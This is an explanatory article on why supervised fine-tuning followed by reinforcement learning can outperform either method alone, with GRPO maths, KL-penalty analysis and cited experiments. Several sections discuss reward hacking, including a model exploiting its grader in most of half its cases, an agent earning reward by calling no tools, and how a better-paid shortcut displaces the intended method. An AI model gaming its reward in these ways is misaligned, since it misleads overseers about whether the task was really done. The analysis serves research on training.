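# Why supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning can beat either alone on narrow, structured data

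## The argument and its terms

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, then often fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Two methods dominate fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers, called demonstrations, until it gives them high probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Many developers run SFT first and then RL.

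Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning sometimes beats either one alone by a wide margin on a narrow, structured dataset, meaning training data for one kind of task with a fixed format and few underlying rules. The reason is not obvious. A model that imitates the correct answers in the demonstrations well might seem to have little to gain from a reward, and a reward that separates right from wrong might seem to make the demonstrations unnecessary.

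*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a clear example. The task is to turn a problem described in words into a dynamic program, a formulation that breaks the problem into smaller overlapping ones. Before either kind of fine-tuning, the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 9.1% of the test problems. RL alone raised this to 23.5%, SFT alone to 34.1%, and SFT followed by RL to 58.3%. The sequence added 49.2 percentage points, about ten more than the two separate gains combined.

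Other tasks do not show the wide margin seen in the dynamic-programming case. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT raised the mean reward on altered test tasks from 0.340 to 0.855, and a further RL stage raised it only to 0.858. RL without SFT reached 0.370 after 60 steps. Any explanation of the dynamic-programming result has to be consistent with results like this one.

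One explanation, the inductive-bias argument, is that demonstrations steer the model towards the intended way of solving the task, which a reward alone does not specify, and that RL then makes the result robust to changes in the task.

### What each method optimises

Both methods adjust a policy. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. SFT takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ prompts $x_i$, each paired with a demonstration $y_i$, and changes $\theta$ to make the following loss small:

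$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The SFT loss is minus the log-probability of the demonstration, averaged over the dataset. If the model gives a demonstration a probability of 0.02, the loss on it is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 1 it is zero. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula. In the tasks the paper surveys, a demonstration is worked reasoning followed by a final answer, so SFT trains the model on a method as well as a result.

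The SFT loss does not depend on whether an answer is correct. When a problem has several solutions and the dataset contains only one, SFT lowers the probability of the others just as it does for mistakes. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) regard this as a main reason a later RL stage can help in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*.

RL replaces the demonstration with a score $r(x,y)$. The score is a verifiable reward when a program computes it by a fixed rule, for instance 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Each answer that the model samples during training is a rollout. The usual objective, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, treat as common to most fine-tuning, is to maximise

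$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{start}}$, the policy with which RL begins. In pure RL that is the base model, and in SFT-then-RL it is the model that SFT has produced. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

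$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose that only two answers are possible and that RL brings one of them to a probability of 0.9. The divergence from the starting policy is about 0.37 if that policy gave the answer a probability of 0.5, and about 3.82 if it gave it 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalties are roughly 0.04 and 0.38, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The penalty for reaching the same answer, with the same reward, therefore depends on where RL begins. Some treatments omit the penalty, as the theory in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) does for simplicity. The starting policy still matters in that case, because it determines which rollouts the model samples and therefore which ones can be rewarded.

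Many RL pipelines use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to turn scores into updates. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of rollouts, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and scales the result by the group's spread. The result is each rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than expected. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one rollout in four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so before scaling the correct rollout is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group's average instead. When every rollout in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns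 nothing from that prompt. The pipeline in *Learning What to Learn* (2026) filters out samples with all-zero rewards for this reason.

### A card game with two rules

GeneralPoints, a test environment introduced by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, helps illustrate the argument. The model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. A solver checks in advance that every hand has a solution. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of these cards. The prompt states which rule applies.

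Test hands under the training rule are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. Hands under the altered rule are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they differ from the training data in a specified way.

Jin and colleagues work through a hand of ace, 3, king and 6, with the ace as 1. Under the training rule the king is 10, and a solution is

$$(10 \times 3) - (6 \div 1) = 24.$$

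Under the test rule the king is 13, and a solution is

$$(6 \times (13 - 1)) \div 3 = 24.$$

Each formula fails under the other rule. With the king as 13, the training solution comes to 33, and with the king as 10, the test solution comes to 18. The model must list the four card values before it writes the formula, so it can fail at either step. It may list the king as 10 although the prompt gives 13, or it may list 13 and then get the arithmetic wrong. Because training never includes a calculation with 11, 12 or 13, the OOD score mixes these failures.

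In Chu and colleagues' sample prompt for the 11-12-13 rule, one line of the output template still counts the face cards as 10. Jin and colleagues print the same template with a placeholder there, so the line may be only an error in the figure. If the real test prompts contained it, some of the measured failures would be due to contradictory instructions.

The model earns 5 points for a correct equation. It loses 1 point for a legal equation that uses each card once but whose result is not 24, 2 points for an equation with numbers that are not in the hand, and 3 points for any other illegal equation. It has up to five attempts at each hand, with feedback from the verifier between attempts, and also loses 1 point if it runs out of attempts.

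In their main comparison, Chu and colleagues use "RL" to mean PPO applied to a model that has already been through SFT. They are therefore comparing more SFT with SFT followed by RL. They tried RL without any SFT in a separate experiment.

### Inductive bias and two kinds of shortcut

In the GeneralPoints training data, every face card counts as 10. A model can fit this data perfectly either by reading the value of the face cards from the prompt or by treating them as 10 whatever the prompt says. These two approaches give different answers only if the rule changes.

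Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of several solutions that fit the training signal equally well. It may come from the network's design, the training algorithm, what the model learned in its general training, or the point from which training starts. The argument relies on this last source, because SFT sets the starting point for RL and thereby biases it.

Researchers use the word "shortcut" for two problems that arise when the bias points the wrong way.

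A reward shortcut is a way to earn reward without doing the intended task. If a verifier checked only that a formula equals 24, the answer 4 × 6 would earn full marks on every hand. Exploiting such a shortcut is usually called reward hacking. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained by RL without a safeguard exploited its grader in 49.8% of cases when tested under the prompt it had trained with. GeneralPoints has a stricter verifier, but its graded scale still allows a milder shortcut, because a policy that moves from illegal equations to legal but wrong ones gains 2 points without solving any hand. Jin and colleagues report a pattern of this sort for RL without SFT, in which reward rises while the success rate stays low, though they do not trace it to a particular behaviour.

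An imitation shortcut is a surface pattern, such as counting every face card as 10, that reproduces the demonstrations without the rule behind them. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on models that judge other models' answers, gives a reason why SFT might keep such a pattern and RL might drop it. Suppose the shortcut and the proper rule disagree on one in a thousand demonstrations but on one in ten RL prompts. Dropping the shortcut then improves the SFT loss too little to stand out from training noise, but raises the expected reward by a tenth.

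That reasoning depends on RL prompts where the shortcut fails, and GeneralPoints has none. RL there uses the same rule as SFT, so a model that counts every king as 10 earns full reward throughout. The shortcut therefore satisfies both training objectives, and the reward doesn't directly discourage it. If RL improves OOD performance in this game, the cause must be something other than a penalty on the shortcut.

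### The four claims

The argument breaks down into four claims, each open to a separate test.

1. SFT makes reward reachable. A base model that almost never gives a correct answer in a form the verifier can read leaves RL with nothing to reinforce, and SFT changes that.
2. SFT tilts RL towards the intended solution among those that earn reward. This effect is called anchoring: SFT places the policy near the demonstrated method, and RL tends to stay in the neighbourhood.
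3. SFT alone breaks when the task changes.
4. RL after SFT repairs this.

The argument draws on partial claims from several papers, none of which makes all four. Jiang and colleagues come close when they write that SFT alone may struggle with novel problem structures and that RL often needs extensive exploration where it has no demonstrations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the point about reachable reward: RL might take a model from solving 10% of problems to solving 80%, but at 0% every advantage is zero and the model doesn't improve. Chu and colleagues are the usual source for the brittleness of SFT, and Jin and colleagues for the idea of repair. None of these papers argues directly for anchoring, the claim that makes this an argument about inductive bias.

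One can test the claim about reachable reward by counting how many prompts yield at least one successful rollout before and after SFT. Testing anchoring requires a task with two or more ways to earn the same reward, to see which one RL settles on from different starting points. To test whether SFT is brittle, one can track OOD accuracy as SFT proceeds. To test whether RL repairs that brittleness, one can compare OOD accuracy before and after RL from the same SFT checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

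One of these claims can also hold where another fails. Chu and colleagues found that every RL run on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B failed without SFT, because the model's long, unstructured answers gave the verifier nothing to score. They note that this may not hold for other base models, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL with no SFT. Researchers also disagree about how brittle SFT is. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT on suitable data can match or exceed RL on altered tasks, in which case RL has little left to correct.

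Reachable reward and anchoring are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict that SFT-then-RL will beat pure RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), GRPO alone reached 35.00% accuracy. After SFT on just eight examples that kept the form of an answer but had corrupted reasoning, it reached 69.30%. Accuracy almost doubled even though these examples are very unlikely to have anchored the model to a sound method. Reachable reward could also explain the dynamic-programming result, as its authors suggest as a possible cause that a model of that size cannot reliably find good reasoning from scratch. A large gain from the two-stage sequence is therefore weak evidence for anchoring unless the experiment also shows which solution RL arrived at.

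## How supervised examples make rewards reachable

The claim that SFT makes reward reachable is about $p$, the probability that a single rollout succeeds. The effect of $p$ on GRPO is easy to calculate.

### The chance of a useful group

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-o1*, write the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

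If one rollout in a group of eight is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, its advantage is about 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight get the same score, whether 0 or 1, every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, though the KL penalty can still pull the policy back towards its starting point.

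A useful group therefore needs at least one success and one failure. If the eight rollouts succeed independently, each with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^8$ and all succeed with probability $p^8$, which leaves

$$P(\text{useful group}) = 1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

| Success probability $p$ | Chance of a useful group |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.4 | 98% |
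| 0.95 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% |

SFT does not have to produce a good model to make RL workable. At $p = 0.001$, GRPO needs about 125 prompts, or 1,000 rollouts, for each group that gives a training signal. If a little SFT raises $p$ to 0.05, the model still fails 19 times out of 20, but useful groups become about 42 times as common.

The same formula implies that too much SFT can leave RL with as little signal as no SFT. At $p = 0.95$ the share of useful groups is back down to 34%, and it keeps falling as the model approaches perfection. This does little harm if the model has really mastered the task. It matters when the model is perfect on the training prompts for the wrong reason, like a GeneralPoints player that counts every king as 10. Such a model could fail under the altered rule, yet RL would have no signal from the training prompts to correct it. The calculation therefore predicts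 that RL helps when it starts from a middle range of SFT checkpoints.

A model can have a moderate average success rate and still produce little training signal, because $p$ differs from prompt to prompt. If a model always solves 40% of the prompts and never solves the rest, its average is 0.4, but none of its groups are useful. SFT can move a model toward this extreme if it makes the samples for each prompt nearly identical, a loss of variety known as entropy collapse.

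A starting policy with a very low $p$ needs help to get useful groups, but SFT is only one way to provide it. Larger groups help, though slowly. At $p = 0.001$, a group of 64 is useful about 6% of the time, and a 50% chance requires roughly 700 rollouts per prompt. Partial credit also helps, because two wrong answers can then earn different scores.

### What the starting policy limits in theory

The useful-group formula describes a single step of training. Two theoretical papers analyze how the starting policy affects a whole RL run. One covers the best result the run can reach, and the other covers how much training it takes to get there.

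Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, derive the policy that perfectly maximises a right-or-wrong reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the starting policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, the ideal policy succeeds with probability

$$f_\beta(p) = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-p) + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

Ideal RL multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. At that setting, a starting probability of 0.001 rises only to 0.007, while 0.05 rises to 0.28, 0.4 to 0.83, and 0.95 to 0.99. The gain is largest in the middle and small at both ends, as with useful groups, although this calculation involves no sampling.

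Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies what a model can already do and cannot discover solutions whose starting probability $p$ is negligible. Their theorem rules out success only where $p$ is exactly zero. For small $p$, it limits the gain to $(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p$, a limit that loosens as the penalty $\beta$ weakens. Many experiments use a $\beta$ much smaller than 0.5. At $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about $e^{100}$, and the ideal policy would succeed almost always even from $p = 0.001$. With penalties that weak, the obstacle is finding that policy during training.

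Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse the cost of that search. Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^\star_\beta$ is the ideal policy under the KL penalty. The coefficient is the largest factor by which RL would have to raise the probability of any answer. Coverage is good when the coefficient is small. With a right-or-wrong reward and a weak penalty, the ideal policy puts nearly all its probability on correct answers and keeps their relative proportions. Each correct answer then becomes about $1/p$ times as likely as before, so the coefficient is roughly 1,000 if the hardest prompt has $p = 0.001$ and 20 if it has $p = 0.05$. This fits the informal reading that Foster and colleagues give, which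 is the number of answers one must draw from the starting policy before a good one turns up by chance.

They prove that poor coverage makes learning computationally expensive in the worst case. Consider any algorithm that reliably finds a near-ideal policy on every problem with a coverage coefficient up to $C^\star$. Either it asks for the reward of at least an eighth as many answers as there are possible answers, which amounts to trying them one by one, or it must draw a number of samples of at least the order of

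$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^\star\right\}$$

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden answer that earns a high reward. An algorithm can search for parameters that make this answer likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$, or it can sample from the starting policy until the answer appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws.

The theorem assumes that every policy the learner considers is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of a linear score over $d$ features, much like a network in which only the last layer can change, and that the ideal policy belongs to this family. The goal is to maximize reward minus a KL penalty, with rewards scaled to differ by at most 1. The algorithm can use the model only by sampling answers and observing their features. The term involving $d$ weakens the bound when there are few features. The simpler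 statement that the work required grows with coverage holds only when $d$ is at least about $\beta^{-3}$, which is a million features at $\beta = 0.01$.

The theorem concerns computation, and poor coverage does not necessarily increase the amount of reward data needed. An earlier algorithm, XPO, adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers and needs an amount of reward data that does not depend on coverage. But no one knows how to run XPO efficiently, and Foster and colleagues show, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no algorithm exploring only with policies from this family can be efficient in both data and computation. Algorithms that explore passively, by sampling from the current policy with no incentive for novelty, can also need more reward data when coverage is poor, as earlier work proved for Online DPO. GRPO also samples from its current policy and has no novelty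 bonus in its standard form, so it probably needs more reward data too, but Foster and colleagues do not analyse it.

Good coverage is enough for efficient learning under the same assumptions. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs a number of samples that grows polynomially with the coverage coefficient, but the amount of reward data it uses does not grow with the coefficient.

None of these results is specifically about an SFT stage, but the starting policy in the theorem can be an SFT checkpoint, and SFT on good answers should lower the coefficient. (SFT also moves the point from which the KL penalty measures distance, so the ideal policy changes slightly.) Another observation in the paper suggests why a small amount of SFT can have a large effect. The ratio for a whole answer of $H$ tokens can be $2^H$ even when the ratio for each token is at most 2. SFT that doubled the probability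 of each token in a fixed 20-token pattern would therefore make the whole pattern over a million times as likely.

### Training on wrong examples

If SFT helps RL mainly by making reward reachable, the reasoning in the demonstrations may not need to be correct. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* tests this with OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

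The researchers based the errors they inserted on ones the model had made. They ran a preliminary round of GRPO and collected 601 wrong solutions. Six types of error covered 93.51% of these: miscalculating, inventing a number, using the wrong operator, using a number from the problem in the wrong place, adding an unnecessary step and omitting a necessary one. A program then put one error into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything that followed, so the solution kept its structure but reached a wrong result.

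The program corrupted the reasoning, the final answer, or both, in 10% to 100% of a dataset's examples. Combining these three options with six error types, two positions, and ten proportions gave 360 corrupted datasets, and a clean one brought the total to 361. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on each dataset, then applied GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, rewarding correct answers to the original problems. They mainly report pass@2, the share of test problems that at least one of two samples solves.

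After SFT alone, pass@2 was 43.61% with clean data and averaged 13.80% with fully corrupted data. After GRPO, clean data gave 60.71%, and the average at every level of corruption was within 0.5 percentage points of that. The worst single dataset ended 1.83 points below the clean-data result.

The recovery from the worst SFT checkpoint provides a check on the group calculation. That checkpoint scored 43.57 points below the clean one, so its pass@2 was about 0.04%, which implies a $p$ of roughly 0.0002. At that rate, only about one group in 600 would be useful. The GRPO run without SFT lasted 40,000 steps with eight rollouts each, and a run that long would still yield about 60 useful groups even if $p$ never rose. Each useful group can raise $p$ and make the next one more likely. A low starting probability therefore need not stop RL if the run is long and the fault is easy to correct. The fault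 may well have been easy to correct here, because SFT did the most damage when the reasoning was right and only the final answer was wrong.

A second experiment removed almost all the mathematics from the demonstrations. Each "form-only" example had three lines: a question asking for the sum of two numbers, a sentence stating the sum, and the answer. In the corrupted version the sum was wrong; one example gives 655 + 115 as 26.

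| SFT before GRPO | Pass@2 after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Full, correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| 8 form-only examples, correct sums | 60.93% |
| 8 form-only examples, wrong sums | 69.30% |

The researchers also tried form-only sets of 16 to 256 examples. Except for the eight correct sums, nearly all the form-only sets led to better results than any of the 361 GSM8K datasets. The best set with correct sums led to a result 9.11 points higher than the clean GSM8K solutions did.

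The researchers conclude that SFT teaches form (the layout of a solution) and that RL then discovers function (reasoning that works). They also found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy after SFT and its accuracy after GRPO. The claim about SFT has good support. Eight sums with wrong results can hardly teach a model to solve word problems, but they do show where the reasoning goes and how to mark the final answer. This format mattered because the grader accepted an answer only in an exact pattern at the end of the text.

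The word "discovers" overstates the results. Before any of this training, the base model already had a reported accuracy of 21.99% with one sample per problem. After GRPO without SFT, it solved 80.1% of the test problems at least once in 32 samples, and the other training routes improved on this by less than 10 points. Much of the reasoning was evidently already within the model's reach. RL may mostly have made that reasoning more reliable, as Ni and colleagues' account would predict.

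The 21.99% figure also makes it harder to explain why GRPO alone did so poorly. At $p = 0.22$, about 86% of groups of eight would provide a useful training signal. If the figure comes from a more lenient grader or a different prompt, the model's success rate during RL may have been far lower, and a lack of reachable reward could still explain the weak result. If it comes from the strict grader, something else held GRPO back.

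It is also unclear why the form-only sets beat full, correct solutions. The researchers suspect that long training on detailed solutions narrows what RL later explores. Results from the fully corrupted datasets count against another explanation, that the clean solutions left too few training problems unsolved. Those datasets produced much weaker SFT models but ended at about the same level. The form-only sets differ from the GSM8K sets in both content and size, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of simple examples from the effect of having few of them.

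The headline result of 69.30% also needs some caution. With eight examples, wrong sums led to a score 8.37 points higher than correct sums. It is hard to see why wrong arithmetic would help, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance. A difference of eight or nine points between two runs may therefore mean little. The gap between 35% and 60% or more is much more reliable, because every form of SFT the researchers tried beat GRPO alone.

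These results come from one model with a billion parameters and one kind of mathematics problem. The researchers expect that larger models might need even less guidance on form. They did not test the models on altered tasks, so the results do not show whether SFT is brittle or whether RL repairs that brittleness.

### Two tasks where RL stalled without SFT

In two other experiments, RL from the untuned model made almost no progress. Both papers put at least part of the blame on format.

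Fang and colleagues trained a model to identify types of human cell. Each puzzle lists the most active genes in each of 8 to 15 cells from one donor, and the model must match the cells to a shuffled list of the same number of cell types. The reward is 1 if every match is correct, 0 if any is wrong and −1 if the format is invalid. Without SFT, the reward did not improve and the answers grew much longer. The model solved 32.88% of the test puzzles after SFT on 3,912 correct solutions by OpenAI's o1 model, followed by GRPO.

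Fang and colleagues attribute the failure to formatting errors and wrong labels, but their test results suggest that the labels were the bigger problem. The untuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used a valid format in 94.25% of its answers, but it labelled only 13.5% of the cells correctly and solved none of the 1,095 test puzzles. If its guesses were independent, it would solve an eight-cell puzzle about once in nine million attempts. With the five rollouts per group used here, roughly a quarter of groups would contain an invalid answer and so produce non-zero advantages, but those advantages could only teach the model to keep to the format.

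SFT changed how often the model fully solved a puzzle. After being fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning, the same model solved 24.75% of the test puzzles. At that rate, about three-quarters of groups of five attempts would contain both a correct and an incorrect solution. Here SFT taught the model about the task itself, which eight examples of layout could not have done.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models that act by calling software tools) to avoid tools with more access than a task requires. In the training environment, the low-privilege tools returned an error on the first call and worked on the second, so the agent had to try them again. When the researchers applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reward soon collapsed to almost zero and stayed there. After SFT on 1,994 example interactions, the reward rose steadily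 during GRPO and came close to its maximum.

They hypothesize that the untuned model could not reliably write valid tool calls or sustain an exchange over several turns. That is plausible, but they give no breakdown of the failed rollouts, and in their worked examples the closely related Qwen3-4B makes valid calls before any such training. The reward formula suggests another possible explanation. Completing the task with low-privilege tools earns 1, while using a high-privilege tool too early incurs a penalty of 1. Calling no tool at all earns 0.1, before small adjustments for length and efficiency. A model that seldom completes the task but often picks the wrong tool would therefore earn more by calling no tool, and once every rollout does that, their rewards differ only by the small adjustments.

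## How the starting point selects between solution and shortcut

An agent that earns a small reward by calling no tools has found a reward shortcut. According to the anchoring claim, SFT makes such outcomes less likely by raising the probability of the intended method before RL begins. How much of that advantage remains after RL depends on the relative rewards of the competing strategies and the strength of the KL penalty.

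### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RL with a penalty of strength $\beta$ maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard device for handling such a constraint. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

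$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^\star(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy is therefore the starting policy with each answer reweighted by its reward. Ni and colleagues' formula for the success probability under ideal RL is the special case in which every answer scores either 1 or 0.

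*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewrites the whole objective as

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)+\beta\log Z$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So $\pi^\star$ is the only optimum, and RL with a KL penalty amounts to reducing the policy's divergence from it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that researchers working on language-model fine-tuning largely rediscovered it.

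Dividing the formula for one answer $a$ by the formula for another answer $b$ removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^\star(a)}{\pi^\star(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio keeps its starting value. The same holds for whole strategies, as long as every answer from either strategy earns the same reward.

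### Two strategies with equal reward

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 to answers that use either the intended method or a shortcut the verifier cannot detect, and 0 to all others. Before SFT, the model uses the intended method in 2% of its answers and the shortcut in 20%. SFT on demonstrations of the intended method changes these shares to 50% and 5%. With $\beta=0.1$, ideal RL then multiplies the weight of every answer that earns the reward by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which leaves almost no failures.

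| Policy | Intended method | Shortcut | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| Base model after RL | 9.1% | 90.9% | under 0.1% |
| Model after SFT | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Model after SFT and RL | 90.9% | 9.1% | under 0.1% |

Both RL runs end with an average reward of almost exactly 1, so their final rewards don't distinguish what they learned. A shortage of reward does not explain the difference, because the runs start with success rates of 22% and 55%, at which 86% and 99% of groups of eight rollouts contain both a success and a failure. Pure RL has plenty of signal in this example but mostly learns the shortcut from it, so the benefit of anchoring is separate from the benefit of making reward reachable.

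In this example, SFT changed the ratio of the intended method to the shortcut from 1:10 to 10:1, and RL left that ratio unchanged. Changing $\beta$ affects only how often the policy fails. At $\beta=0.5$, a policy trained with RL from the base model would still fail 32% of the time, and it would still use the shortcut ten times as often as the intended method.

SFT therefore has to make the intended method more likely relative to the shortcut, and raising the success rate alone does not do this. An imitation shortcut, such as counting every king as 10 in GeneralPoints, also fits the demonstrations, so SFT can strengthen both.

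### Training without a penalty

Some RL algorithms, such as the GRPO variant DAPO, have no KL penalty. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) used both DAPO and GRPO in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* to train models that read both images and text. Without a KL penalty, every policy that always succeeds is optimal, whatever mixture of methods it uses, so the mixture the model ends up with depends on the course of training.

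A simple model of that course gives each strategy $i$ an adjustable score $\theta_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

If $J=\sum_j \pi_j r_j$ is the average reward, its exact gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-J)$$

For two strategies $a$ and $b$ that both earn 1, the logarithm of their ratio is $\theta_a-\theta_b$. Training in very small steps changes it at the rate

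$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=(\pi_a-\pi_b)(1-J)$$

This is positive whenever $a$ is the more common strategy and some answers still fail, so $a$'s lead grows. Each success receives the same advantage, but the more common strategy is sampled more often and so gets more reinforcement. In a group of eight rollouts, a strategy with probability 0.20 appears at least once 83% of the time, while one with probability 0.02 appears only 15% of the time.

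The following ratios use the numbers from the table and treat all failures as one option. In RL from the base model, the shortcut starts 10 to 1 ahead of the intended method. Its lead grows to about 52 to 1 when the model succeeds in 90% of its attempts, and to about 169 to 1 at 99%. In RL from the SFT checkpoint, the intended method starts 10 to 1 ahead, and its lead grows to about 82 to 1 at a 99% success rate. This lead grows less because the run starts with fewer failures, and a lead widens only while failures remain.

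*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the same pressure to the RL objective. Maximising expected reward pushes a policy towards a single outcome, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome, so that outcomes settle at probabilities proportional to their rewards. With this change and no KL penalty, two strategies with equal reward should become equally common, and the head start from SFT would disappear. Anchoring therefore depends partly on a tendency of ordinary RL that the paper treats as a defect.

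Unlike the softmax calculation, a real network shares its weights across answers and prompts and learns from a limited number of rollouts, so chance can erode or exaggerate a lead. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless gives reason to expect concentration in real networks, even with a small KL penalty. A network can easily learn to give one valid answer nearly all the probability, but reproducing the full spread of the ideal policy is hard. If the network cannot represent that policy exactly, a small $\beta$ drives training towards fewer and fewer valid answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

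### A shortcut that earns more

Verifiers make mistakes, and a shortcut can earn more than the intended method. Suppose the shortcut scores 1.0 and the intended method 0.8, and that SFT has put the intended method 10 to 1 ahead. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy has a ratio of

$$10\times e^{-0.2/0.1}\approx 1.35$$

so the intended method is only just ahead. At $\beta=0.02$ the exponential factor is $e^{-10}$. The lead is gone, and the shortcut is about 2,200 times as common as the intended method.

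In general, the intended method $a$ stays ahead of a better-paid shortcut $b$ only if

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(b)}>\frac{r(b)-r(a)}{\beta}$$

The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so a 10 to 1 lead withstands a reward gap of 0.2 only if $\beta$ is above about 0.087. At $\beta=0.02$, SFT would have to produce a lead of more than 22,000 to 1 to withstand the same gap.

Penalties in practice can be much weaker than that. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a default KL coefficient of 0.001. At that value, the formula implies that a reward gap of 0.0023 would cancel a 10 to 1 lead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers to which the starting policy gives any probability. A softmax gives every answer some probability, so the size of the lead makes no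 difference in that limit.

Anchoring can therefore break a tie, but it cannot mend a wrong reward.

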